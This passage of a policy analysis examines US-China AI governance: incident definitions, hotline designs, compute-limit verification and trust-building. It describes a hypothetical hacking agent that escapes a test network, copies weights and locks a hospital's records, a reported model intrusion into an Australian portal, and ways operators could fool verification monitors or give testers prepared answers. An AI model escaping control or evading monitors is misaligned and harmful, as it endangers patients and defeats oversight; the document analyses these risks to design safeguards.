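The presidents have also said they want a relationship of "strategic stability". Arms-control specialists use the phrase to mean that neither nuclear power would gain by striking first. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit. In Washington the phrase often means reducing risk between rivals. Beijing adds respect for its "core interests", Taiwan above all, and wants the United States to stop defining the relationship mainly as competition. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", which holds as long as nobody treats the phrase as a rule. If Washington announced new chip controls, Chinese officials could call them a breach of strategic stability, and American officials would see no connection.

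Even within the United States, "frontier model" can mean different systems, depending on whether a rule uses a compute threshold or a capability test. The California and New York thresholds would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that is mediocre at hacking, but not one trained with 4 × 10^25 that finds software flaws nobody else can. The June order's test of cyber capabilities would probably cover only the second model.

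*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, describes a rough consensus forming around compute. It reports that South Korea uses about 10^26 operations as a reference point and that TC260's framework has a tier for advanced systems near the same figure. If so, a number from American policy has made its way into a non-binding Chinese document, possibly through South Korea. A common number would help the two governments agree on which models to test before release. It would be a poor trigger for alerts, because a fairly small model with the right tools can break into a hospital's network.

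### What American and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of the two countries' vocabulary. It covers 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Most were government policies and standards, but 16 came from companies, including technical reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It leaves out state and city rules, international declarations and think-tank reports.

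Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages. They marked 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, and labelled each by the risk or way of governing AI it discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of them separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap means that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" means that there were also important differences, and "weak" means that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

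| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration or licensing; labels on AI content; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
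| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The US and China agreed more on the risks of AI than on how to address them. Their overlap was weak on risk assessments and disclosure, which make up most of what California's SB 53 requires, so these areas matter most for the claim that China would copy American rules.

Some of the moderate overlaps hide large differences. Both countries wanted outside audits, but the American documents presented independence as the purpose of these audits, while the Chinese ones offered an outside evaluator as an option for companies that couldn't do the work themselves. Both also mentioned chemical weapons. CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security" in its benchmark, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's order focused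 on how much easier a model made it to build a weapon than the internet already did. A model that refuses to print a recipe could pass a Chinese-style test but still fail an American-style one if it helps a chemist work out why an experiment keeps failing.

The study is a good guide to what officials and companies were writing in early 2024, but much has changed since. As Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge, about 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's now-revoked order. China has changed too. For example, the study found little Chinese concern about AI's ability to persuade people, but DeepSeek's 2026 policy covers harmful manipulation. The method was also fairly subjective, since the researchers didn't measure how consistently different readers labelled the same passage.

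For an earlier comparison, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Wasil and Durgin searched for public statements by officials, leading scholars and people at AI companies. Their Chinese-language search started with the term for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In both countries they found people worried about AI that improves itself very rapidly or escapes human control. Peking University computer scientists, for instance, wrote that catastrophe was the default result of an intelligence explosion. But Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common the worry was. They also quote four American senators who conceded that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI means, so American negotiators would have to settle some definitions at home before offering them to China.

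### An agent escapes into the other country

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new AI agent can hack. The agent is supposed to attack a dummy server in a closed network, but it finds a badly configured machine and gets onto the internet without anyone noticing.

Whether this is already an incident depends on the definition. It qualifies under *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which includes events that could have caused harm, but not yet under *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), which requires danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. At this stage the company doesn't know of anything to report, and nobody in China has seen anything they could misread.

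Four hours later, the agent uses a leaked password to enter a hospital's server in Chengdu and copies some files. The hospital's security team sees an intruder with an American IP address. If the break-in is serious enough, Chinese rules give the hospital at most four hours to report it. Chinese officials could therefore know about the intrusion eight hours after the escape, while Washington knows nothing. Because the intruder has stolen data and hasn't asked for a ransom, the break-in looks like espionage.

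After ten hours the company notices odd traffic and cuts the agent off. This stops the agent if it depends on a model running in the company's own data centre, but not if it has copied the model's weights to a rented server. The White House's October directive requires the company to report such an incident but sets no penalty, and California's 15-day limit doesn't apply because nobody is hurt, so the federal government might learn of the incident that evening or much later.

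A real case suggests that notification could come much later. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model entered a restricted part of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and called the event a "hack". OpenAI said its model had reached aggregate statistics and file names, while Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra too. Australia is an American ally, and a Chinese leader would have less reason to accept an innocent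 explanation.

Twenty hours after the escape, a program the agent left behind locks the hospital's records, and surgeons postpone operations. Lives are now in danger, so it is much easier to call this an incident. But Chinese security officials have been looking at evidence of an American break-in for 12 hours, and they may take the locked records for sabotage. If Washington now tells them it was an accident, it is saying what a guilty government would also say. Had Washington told them at hour ten, the explanation would have been more believable, and the hospital might have found the program before it ran.

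The technical evidence would show what an intruder did, but not whether anyone intended it. Hugging Face had a related problem when it investigated July's break-in. The American models it tried first blocked the work because their providers couldn't distinguish launching an attack from responding to one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

A Chinese AI agent that escaped into an American hospital's computer systems would cause a similar problem, because China's reporting rules have gaps and the agent's developer might not have to report the escape to the Chinese government.

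### What a common definition would need

The hospital case suggests a definition based on what the AI system does. It would cover a system that has entered computers in the other country without permission, or one that has escaped its developer's control and could do so. The definition leaves out intent because Chinese officials can't know it eight hours after the escape, and it leaves out harm because a warning is most useful before any occurs. Elmgren and Koh's definition would have missed the Australian case, where nobody's life or property was in danger.

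A broad definition could produce too many alerts, and officials who get one every day will stop reading them. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes a way to decide which incidents justify an alert. Officials first rate the harm on a five-level scale. If the rating is too low to justify an alert by itself, they ask whether stopping the incident from spreading requires several countries to act together, and whether any irreversible harm reaches beyond one country. A near miss can still justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers probably share. The escaped agent would meet the test for spread once it reached Chengdu, long before anyone postponed an operation.

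Both governments would also need the same form, with at least these fields:

| Field | Why the hospital case needs it |
|---|---|
| When the event began, and when somebody noticed | Officials can match the alert to the intrusion they have already seen |
| Developer and model, or "AI suspected" | The hospital can't tell that its intruder is an AI |
| What the system did, chosen from a list of acts | "Entered a network" translates better than "security threat" |
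| Harm so far, on a common scale | "None yet" is still worth reporting |
| Countries and networks affected | Other victims may not know |
| Whether the developer can stop it | Copied weights change the whole response |
| Whether a person directed it, with "not yet known" allowed | A sender who has to be certain will wait too long |
| Network addresses and file fingerprints | The hospital can find the hidden program |
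| Action requested, and time of the next update | Silence after an alert looks suspicious |

Elmgren and Koh suggest that negotiators borrow from existing systems for classifying AI incidents, such as the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

A deadline would be harder to agree on. To arrive before the hospital's own report, an American alert would have to reach Beijing within about four hours of the break-in, but New York and California normally give companies three days or more to report an incident. For Washington to meet a four-hour deadline, American companies would have to detect escapes sooner and report them much faster. Beijing would have to extend its reporting rules to internal tests. A working incident channel would therefore bring the two countries' domestic rules closer together, unlike most of what the governments have discussed.

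### Designs for the hotline

People proposed AI hotlines two years before the governments agreed on one. The published designs differ on whether to include the military and whether the line is only for emergencies.

| Proposal | What it would cover | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhl (2024) | Accidents with civilian and military AI; possibly advance notice of large training runs and new military systems | A new line for leaders, or an existing one |
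| Elmgren and Koh (2026) | Urgent technical facts about accidents, theft and misuse by non-state actors, plus routine exchanges; no attribution or intelligence | Foreign ministries, with technical agencies |
| Godek and Elmgren | Definitions, routine information, alerts and reviews afterwards | A coordinating group with civilian and military subgroups |

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, starts from two Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the 1963 hotline and a 1971 promise to tell each other about nuclear accidents. Ruhl's examples of AI incidents include an American military drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Notice of training runs would be much harder to get than notice of accidents, because companies guard their plans closely and no emergency would force them to talk.

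Elmgren and Koh want a narrower line, run on the American side by the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the CAC. They want civilian agencies to host the line because political crises tend to disrupt military contacts, and they want it used regularly so that it stays ready for use. Existing lines are too slow for the hospital case. A call on the telephone link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice.

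The proposed rule against discussing attribution would be difficult to keep. Clearly hostile acts by a government would be discussed through other channels, but in the hospital case Chinese officials want to know above all whether the American government was responsible. The Americans have to answer that question in their message, even if they can say only that the company is still checking.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum modelled on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. They list shared definitions as its first function and alert procedures as its third. That order makes sense, because a duty officer can't apply a procedure to an event that hasn't been defined. The governments instead began with a communication channel, and Asia Society warns that leaders' support alone may produce "a channel rather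 than a process".

Godek and Elmgren also include military subgroups, which address a weakness in the purely civilian design. The alert would fail if a ministry in Beijing learned that the break-in was an accident but the officers preparing a response didn't. Civilian agencies could still answer the line, as Elmgren and Koh prefer, if each government had a tested way to pass a message to its armed forces within minutes.

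## Verification of commitments

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as an AI incident, each would still wonder whether the other was reporting all of them. Verification lets one party check that another is keeping a commitment without relying on its word. Nothing the two governments have agreed on AI so far provides for verification. They can exchange information without it, but a limit that each accepts only because the other does would be worth little if neither could check the other's compliance.

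How hard it is to check a commitment depends on where the evidence is. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into three groups: those a country can use on its own, those that need the other country to let inspectors in, and those that need special arrangements for the chips.

### What outsiders can and can't see

Promises about public acts are the easiest to check. If both governments agreed to stop companies from releasing the weights of very dangerous models, anyone could see whether a company had put such a model online, and could download and test it.

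Large data centres are also easy to detect because they need so much electricity and cooling. But a satellite image can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the step from finding a data centre to knowing its use "a large leap". A country observing from outside can estimate the largest training run its rival could carry out, but it can't tell whether that run took place.

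Checking test results and safety procedures requires access inside the company. A company could publish a good safety score that came from a different model, or from a test it never ran. Questioning the public version of the model helps only a little. Baker and colleagues point out that this misses any model the company uses privately, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them specially prepared answers. To check whether a company was following its frontier safety policy, an inspector would need access to the model itself, the test records and the staff who ran the tests.

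Some promises can hardly be checked. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that a human should be involved in any major military operation. But a drone's software could require an officer's approval during an inspection and not in a war. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, predicts that detailed rules on AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles.

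Secret use of an existing model is about as hard to detect. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which eight Nvidia H100 chips ran Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A security service could run a model of that size on a single server to hack foreign networks. Baker and colleagues mostly set aside such small-scale use and focus on work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

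### How the main methods work

Verification of a limit on training would probably start with each country declaring how many AI chips it had, of what type, where they were and who owned them. Inspectors could compare these declarations with factory records, because very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. However, Huawei's AI chips come largely from Chinese factories, so Beijing would have to give inspectors access to those factories' records as well.

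The list also has to cover rented chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which is about American export controls, proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computing twice a year. The companies would probably have to pool their reports, since a customer could split one training run between several companies. The list would reveal where a country's data centres are and how powerful they are. Baker and colleagues think governments could accept this, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

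Inspectors would then visit the data centres to count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as "currently deployable", but warns that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding inspections, meant to catch a company actively deceiving its auditors, aren't feasible yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. The inspectors might well be American and Chinese officials. AMC Insights (2026), a blog at Uppsala University, reports that the most common arrangement in a dataset of past inspection regimes was for states to inspect each other, ahead of using new agencies or existing ones.

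Satellites and electricity records help to find undeclared data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In one trial that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Satellite monitoring needs no permission, but access to electricity records does. Those records also may not identify a data centre, because cryptocurrency mines and cold stores draw a steady load day and night too.

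To learn what a chip has been computing, inspectors also need records of its activity. These could come from security features inside the chip, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors on the power supply. Baker and colleagues think chips with built-in logging could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but existing chips might need replacing. Sensors could be added to the chips companies already have.

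Kimpson (2026) tested a sensor of this kind in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson put a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. A program trained on the permitted work (idling and running a model) raised an alarm at anything else. The program caught all 188 episodes in which training was interleaved with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

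That is impressive for a sensor with no access to the data, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre gave one false alarm per 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. A more serious problem is that the operator could secretly train a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like. The monitor could then classify training as normal and raise no alarm.

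A monitor like Kimpson's suits an agreement to stop all training. A limit of 10^26 operations is harder to check, because some training is allowed and inspectors have to measure how much took place. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, draws this distinction and warns against putting most of the field's effort into the easier task. One way to check a limit is to repeat parts of the training, a method that *OVIG* (2026) reviews and that Baker and colleagues combine with power sensors:

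1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them.
2. Afterwards, inspectors choose a few intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats those intervals and checks that it gets the same result.
4. Inspectors add up the computing in all the declared work and compare the total with what the chips' power use implies. A large gap suggests a run that nobody declared.

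The developer has to put its weights, code and training data into the trusted computer, which should output only the result. Researchers still need better ways to detect data and code designed to pass the replay while hiding something else.

Secure checks are meant to show whether a model complies without revealing the model. They can use Confidential Computing, a feature of many recent chips. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the inspectors supply an encrypted test, and both sides read the program that will combine the two before they let it run. The hardware is supposed to run only that program and release a signed result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, which is a serious problem when the likely hacker is a government.

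Mathematical proofs could replace some of the trust in hardware. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several academic and commercial collaborators, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply without disclosing the model's weights. A company first publishes a 6.5-megabyte commitment, which serves as a fingerprint of its model. Anyone can then check a proof against it in about 17 seconds. Pogorelec reports that making the proofs takes about 72 to 94 times the normal computing, but inspectors wouldn't need one for every reply. Requiring proofs for one reply in 1,000, chosen after the replies were written, would add less than 10% to the computing.

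Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with requirements to slow AI development. A valid proof shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the model is safe or how the company is using its other chips. According to *OVIG*, similar proofs for whole training runs are still too expensive for routine large-scale use.

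The least technical method is to ask people. Governments could reward and protect employees who report violations, and inspectors could interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret data centre could face prosecution for leaking state secrets unless the agreement prohibited this, and might not trust that protection. American employees would face fewer obstacles, but many have signed confidentiality agreements.

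| Method | What it can show | How mature it is | What each side must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | How many chips each owner admits to having | Feasible now for new chips; existing ones are only partly traced | Numbers, types, owners and locations |
| Inspections | Whether the inventory is right and the equipment intact | Usable now, but hard to scale | The inside of its data centres |
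| Satellite and power data | Undeclared data centres above about 10 megawatts | In use now; poor at finding small or disguised sites | Nothing for satellites; customers' electricity use for power data |
| Records of chip activity | Whether chips are training, and how much | Experiments and designs | Power or network data; for replays, weights and training data inside a trusted computer |
| Secure checks | Which model ran, or whether it passed a test | Prototypes and pilots | Ideally only the result |
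| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything an employee knows | Usable now; effectiveness unknown | Access to staff, within agreed limits |

Research is most needed on methods that show what chips are doing. The Oxford report judges that verification of AI in data centres is possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten say that until then, inspectors should have chips switched off when they can't tell what the chips are doing, and keep checking that the chips stay off.

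### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the formula for the computing that a run uses:

computing = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but in a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

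| Chips | Days needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 100 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 290 | 10 megawatts |
| 5,000 | 580 | 5 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 1 megawatt |

A cheat can therefore use fewer chips to avoid satellite detection, but training would take longer. A training run on 5,000 chips would take 19 months, and by then competitors might have released something better. A run on 1,000 chips would take almost eight years.

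Now suppose that a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for the forbidden run. Inspectors pick 3 in every 10,000 declared chips at random, 300 in all, and examine their activity records. Any one misused chip has a 99.97% chance of not being picked. The chance that the inspectors miss all 10,000 is

0.9997^10,000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. So inspectors can catch the cheat 95% of the time by examining 300 chips out of a million, which is why random sampling is so attractive. If the country declared ten million chips, the inspectors would have to examine 3,000 for the same result.

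The chance of catching a forbidden run depends on the records that chips keep. If an inspector recognises a misused chip only half the time, the chance of missing the run rises from 5% to about 22%. If chips keep no records, inspectors can see only what is running on the day they visit, so a country with 100,000 chips to spare could start and finish the run between two annual visits.

### Chips that nobody declared

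If the country puts its 10,000 chips in a warehouse that isn't on the list, the inspectors' sample will contain none of them. The inspectors are then certain to miss the training run, even if they examine every declared chip in the country.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat will look for the part where detection is least likely. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching misuse of declared chips but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, they would catch a careful cheat about 30% of the time. Much technical research does not address how to find secret data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to record all data entering or leaving a data centre, but states that undeclared computing is outside its scope.

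There are enough untraced chips to worry about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that many of the other 4.5 million could also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, and 1% of those would be enough for the warehouse in the example.

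A warehouse of that size might be found. It would draw about 10 megawatts, and one 2023 estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are larger than that, few enough to investigate one by one. Quite a few people would also know about it, because building it, wiring it and keeping 10,000 chips running for most of a year takes many workers. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner takes trouble to disguise it. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites.

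The inspectors' job would get easier over time if both countries tracked every new chip from the factory. No more chips could reach secret sites, so inspectors would be looking for a fixed stock that was aging and increasingly slow compared with new chips. The first inventory would therefore be the most important.

### Better algorithms and altered models

Critics of compute limits object that the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling. Suppose better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25. A thousand chips could train it in less than 11 months using one megawatt of power, and satellite images would probably not reveal the site.

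Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but violations would then be harder to detect. If 1,000 chips were misused instead of 10,000, a sample of 3 in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of missing all of them, and inspectors would have to examine ten times as many chips to reduce that chance to 5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s. A run of 10^24 operations would take 100 chips about 290 days, and those chips could fit in a shipping container.

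Baker and colleagues accept that no compute limit can hold forever. They would use verification to monitor frontier AI development, so that governments understood new dangers and had time to prepare defences before everyone could build the same models. This aim is reasonable but more modest than preventing dangerous models, and its value depends on what governments do with the time.

Open-weight models raise a different problem because people can retrain them after release. Inspectors might confirm that a company ran every agreed test and published the exact weights it tested, but anyone can then download the model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Inspecting data centres would not catch this retraining, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model.

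The check therefore has to come before release, and it has to cover what the model could do after someone modifies it. Evaluators can try to remove the safeguards and then test for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek already does part of this: it tests the models it plans to publish without the filters it uses on its website. If a rule banned publishing weights above a certain danger level, everyone would see a breach, but only after the weights had spread.

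### What inspectors could steal

Anyone who can inspect an AI company thoroughly is in a good position to spy on it. A missile inspector could memorise what he saw but couldn't leave with a missile, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the model. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has ruled out intrusive audits, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either.

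China admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a government protect its secrets during a challenge inspection by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors at an AI data centre would need to know what its computers had been doing, and logging them off could hide that.

The usual technical proposal is a small computing cluster that both countries guard. The developer puts its model in, the inspectors put their test in, and only "pass" or "fail" comes out. If it works, this protects the model's weights very well, because a thousand such results contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model with 400 billion parameters takes up more than three trillion bits even at one byte per parameter. The inspectors' questions also stay secret, which they would want if the test was about pathogens.

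Even so, a single test result can reveal a secret. If a Chinese model failed a test because it was too good at breaking into computer networks, American officials would learn of a capability that Chinese intelligence would much rather keep hidden. Neither government is likely to submit its best military or intelligence models, so an agreement would probably cover only commercial models, which would leave a large gap.

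Both sides also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which the company denied having. It seems unlikely that the CAC would accept an American chip's record of its own activity, or that American officials would rely on one from a Huawei chip. This favours simple devices attached from outside, which engineers from both countries could design together. Each side could bring several identical copies and let the other pick at random one to take apart and another to install, so that hiding a back door in any of them would risk discovery.

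### The comparison with missile inspections

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how two hostile governments handled the same conflict. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and their locations, inspected the sites to check the lists, and watched each other destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. Short-notice inspections of declared sites continued for another ten years.

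The Soviet Union could also keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory in Votkinsk and monitored what left it. They could measure large containers and, from 1990, X-ray them, under rules meant to let them identify the missile inside without learning the rest of its design. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket plant in Utah in return.

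Much of this would carry over to AI. The two countries could exchange lists of chips, check them with initial inspections and post inspectors at the gates of chip-packaging factories. The INF Treaty also had the problem of undeclared weapons. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. Inspections had ended in 2001 and had covered only declared sites anyway, so intelligence agencies would have had to find any missile hidden elsewhere.

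The comparison with the INF Treaty fails mainly because that treaty banned an object. Any SS-20 missile found after the deadline was a violation, whatever its intended use. AI chips would stay legal, and the same chip can run hospital software or train a forbidden model, so finding one would not prove a violation. Chips also fit in a hand and belong to companies with customers and trade secrets, whereas an SS-20 was more than 16 metres long and belonged to an army. Finally, better algorithms mean that training an equally capable model takes about a third as much computing power each year, while the materials needed to build an SS-20 did not shrink in this way.

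Data centres resemble nuclear power stations in that both have civilian uses. At nuclear power stations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. Panda (2026) complains in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who write about AI often conflate this kind of inspection with arms control between rivals. An agreement between the United States and China would need some of both. It would have to account for useful civilian equipment, as the IAEA does, but the two rivals would check each other, and neither would be willing to leave the job to an outside agency if its best models were at stake.

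Panda also observes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political even when the technology was limited, and he recommends doing the technical work before politicians ask for it. Some of that work has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and British researchers, calls for research that both countries can trust.

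That research could resemble a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists took their instruments to each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to settle an argument about whether their methods worked. The treaty at issue, which had awaited ratification since 1974, came into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar test with a few hundred old chips and a model that anyone can download. One team would try to hide a training run, and the other would try to find it with sensors like Kimpson's. Both would learn how easily the sensors can be fooled, without having to show each other anything secret.

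## Good faith and trust

Until verification of that kind exists, each government has to judge the other mainly by how it behaves. Even good sensors could not show whether officials in Beijing or Washington would keep some promises, such as answering an alert at three in the morning.

### What good faith looks like

American labour law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith. Officials judge good faith by conduct, specifically whether a party turns up to meetings, sends negotiators who can make decisions and hands over relevant information. The parties don't have to like each other or agree to anything.

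A similar test works for AI talks. A government takes part in good faith if it does four things:

- It sends people with the authority to settle what is under discussion.
- It answers the other side's questions, or explains why it can't.
- It keeps small promises, such as meeting in the month it agreed on.
- It changes its practice at home when it has said it would.

Negotiating in good faith doesn't require wishing the other country well. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times. He could still send the right people to the talks and answer Chinese questions.

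Trust is a belief about what the other side will do. An American official could negotiate in good faith while expecting China to cheat. The same official could, without believing anything China's diplomats say, trust China to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists because that is plainly in its interest. A promise made in good faith may still be broken, since the people who made it may be overruled at home or leave office.

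Countries need little trust to exchange information, but more to promise that each will hold back if the other does. A simple game shows roughly how much trust such a promise takes.

### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose each government can either restrain its AI companies or let them race. The payoffs here are invented, and higher numbers are better for the United States. China faces the same choice with the same numbers.

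| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 | −4 |
| **United States races** | 2 | 0 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for the United States because both countries avoid accidents. If the United States races while China holds back, it gains a lead, but some of the danger remains. The worst outcome is for the United States to hold back while China races, because it then falls behind a rival that is also taking risks.

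Let *p* be the chance that China restrains. The average American payoff from restraint is 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4, and the average payoff from racing is 2*p*. Restraint is better when

7*p* − 4 > 2*p*, so *p* > 0.8

Washington therefore gains from holding back only if it thinks China is more than 80% likely to reciprocate. If it puts the chance at 70%, it will race, even though it would prefer that neither country did. Beijing may reason the same way, in which case both countries race and get 0 instead of 3.

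If verification lets Washington discover quickly that China is racing, Washington can drop its own restraint before it falls far behind, which cuts the loss from −4 to −1. The condition becomes 4*p* − 1 > 2*p*, so *p* only has to exceed 0.5. The threshold is lower because misjudging China now does less damage, even though China is no more honest than before.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone. Someone who agrees with President Trump that "Whoever wins AI wins" might put the payoff from racing alone at 4. Racing is then better whatever China does, and even complete trust wouldn't change that. Game theorists call the game a stag hunt under the first assumption and a prisoner's dilemma under the second. People who disagree about whether to talk to China often seem to disagree about which game the two countries are playing.

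Small steps are one way to build confidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning with "selective sharing", such as discussing incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Dividing every payoff in the game by 100 leaves the threshold at 80%, but a government that guesses wrong loses only a hundredth as much, and it learns something about the other side before anything important is at stake.

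### Why statements prove little

Both governments have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, and Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control. A government that intended to race on AI could make the same statements, since they don't require it to give anything up.

Some more invented numbers show how little such a statement should change anyone's mind. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is an even chance that China sincerely intends restraint. A sincere government would certainly endorse human control, and an insincere one would do so nine times out of ten. After hearing the endorsement, the analyst should raise the estimate from 50% to only 53%:

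0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

Then suppose Beijing does something that a sincere government would do six times out of ten and an insincere one only once. The estimate rises from 50% to 86%, which is enough for restraint in the original game:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

Such an act is a costly signal, meaning one that a party would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds: a government can give something up at once, for example by scrapping weapons, or it can tie its hands so that backing out later would hurt it. Mikhail Gorbachev did the first in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. The withdrawal was a credible signal because a leader planning to invade Western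 Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks in place.

Even an expensive act shows good faith only if it would hurt an insincere government more than a sincere one. If China gave a billion dollars to a United Nations fund for AI, it would spend the same money whether or not Beijing meant to restrain its companies. Letting foreign experts rerun a developer's published safety test would be better evidence, because it would inconvenience an honest developer for a few days but could ruin a dishonest one.

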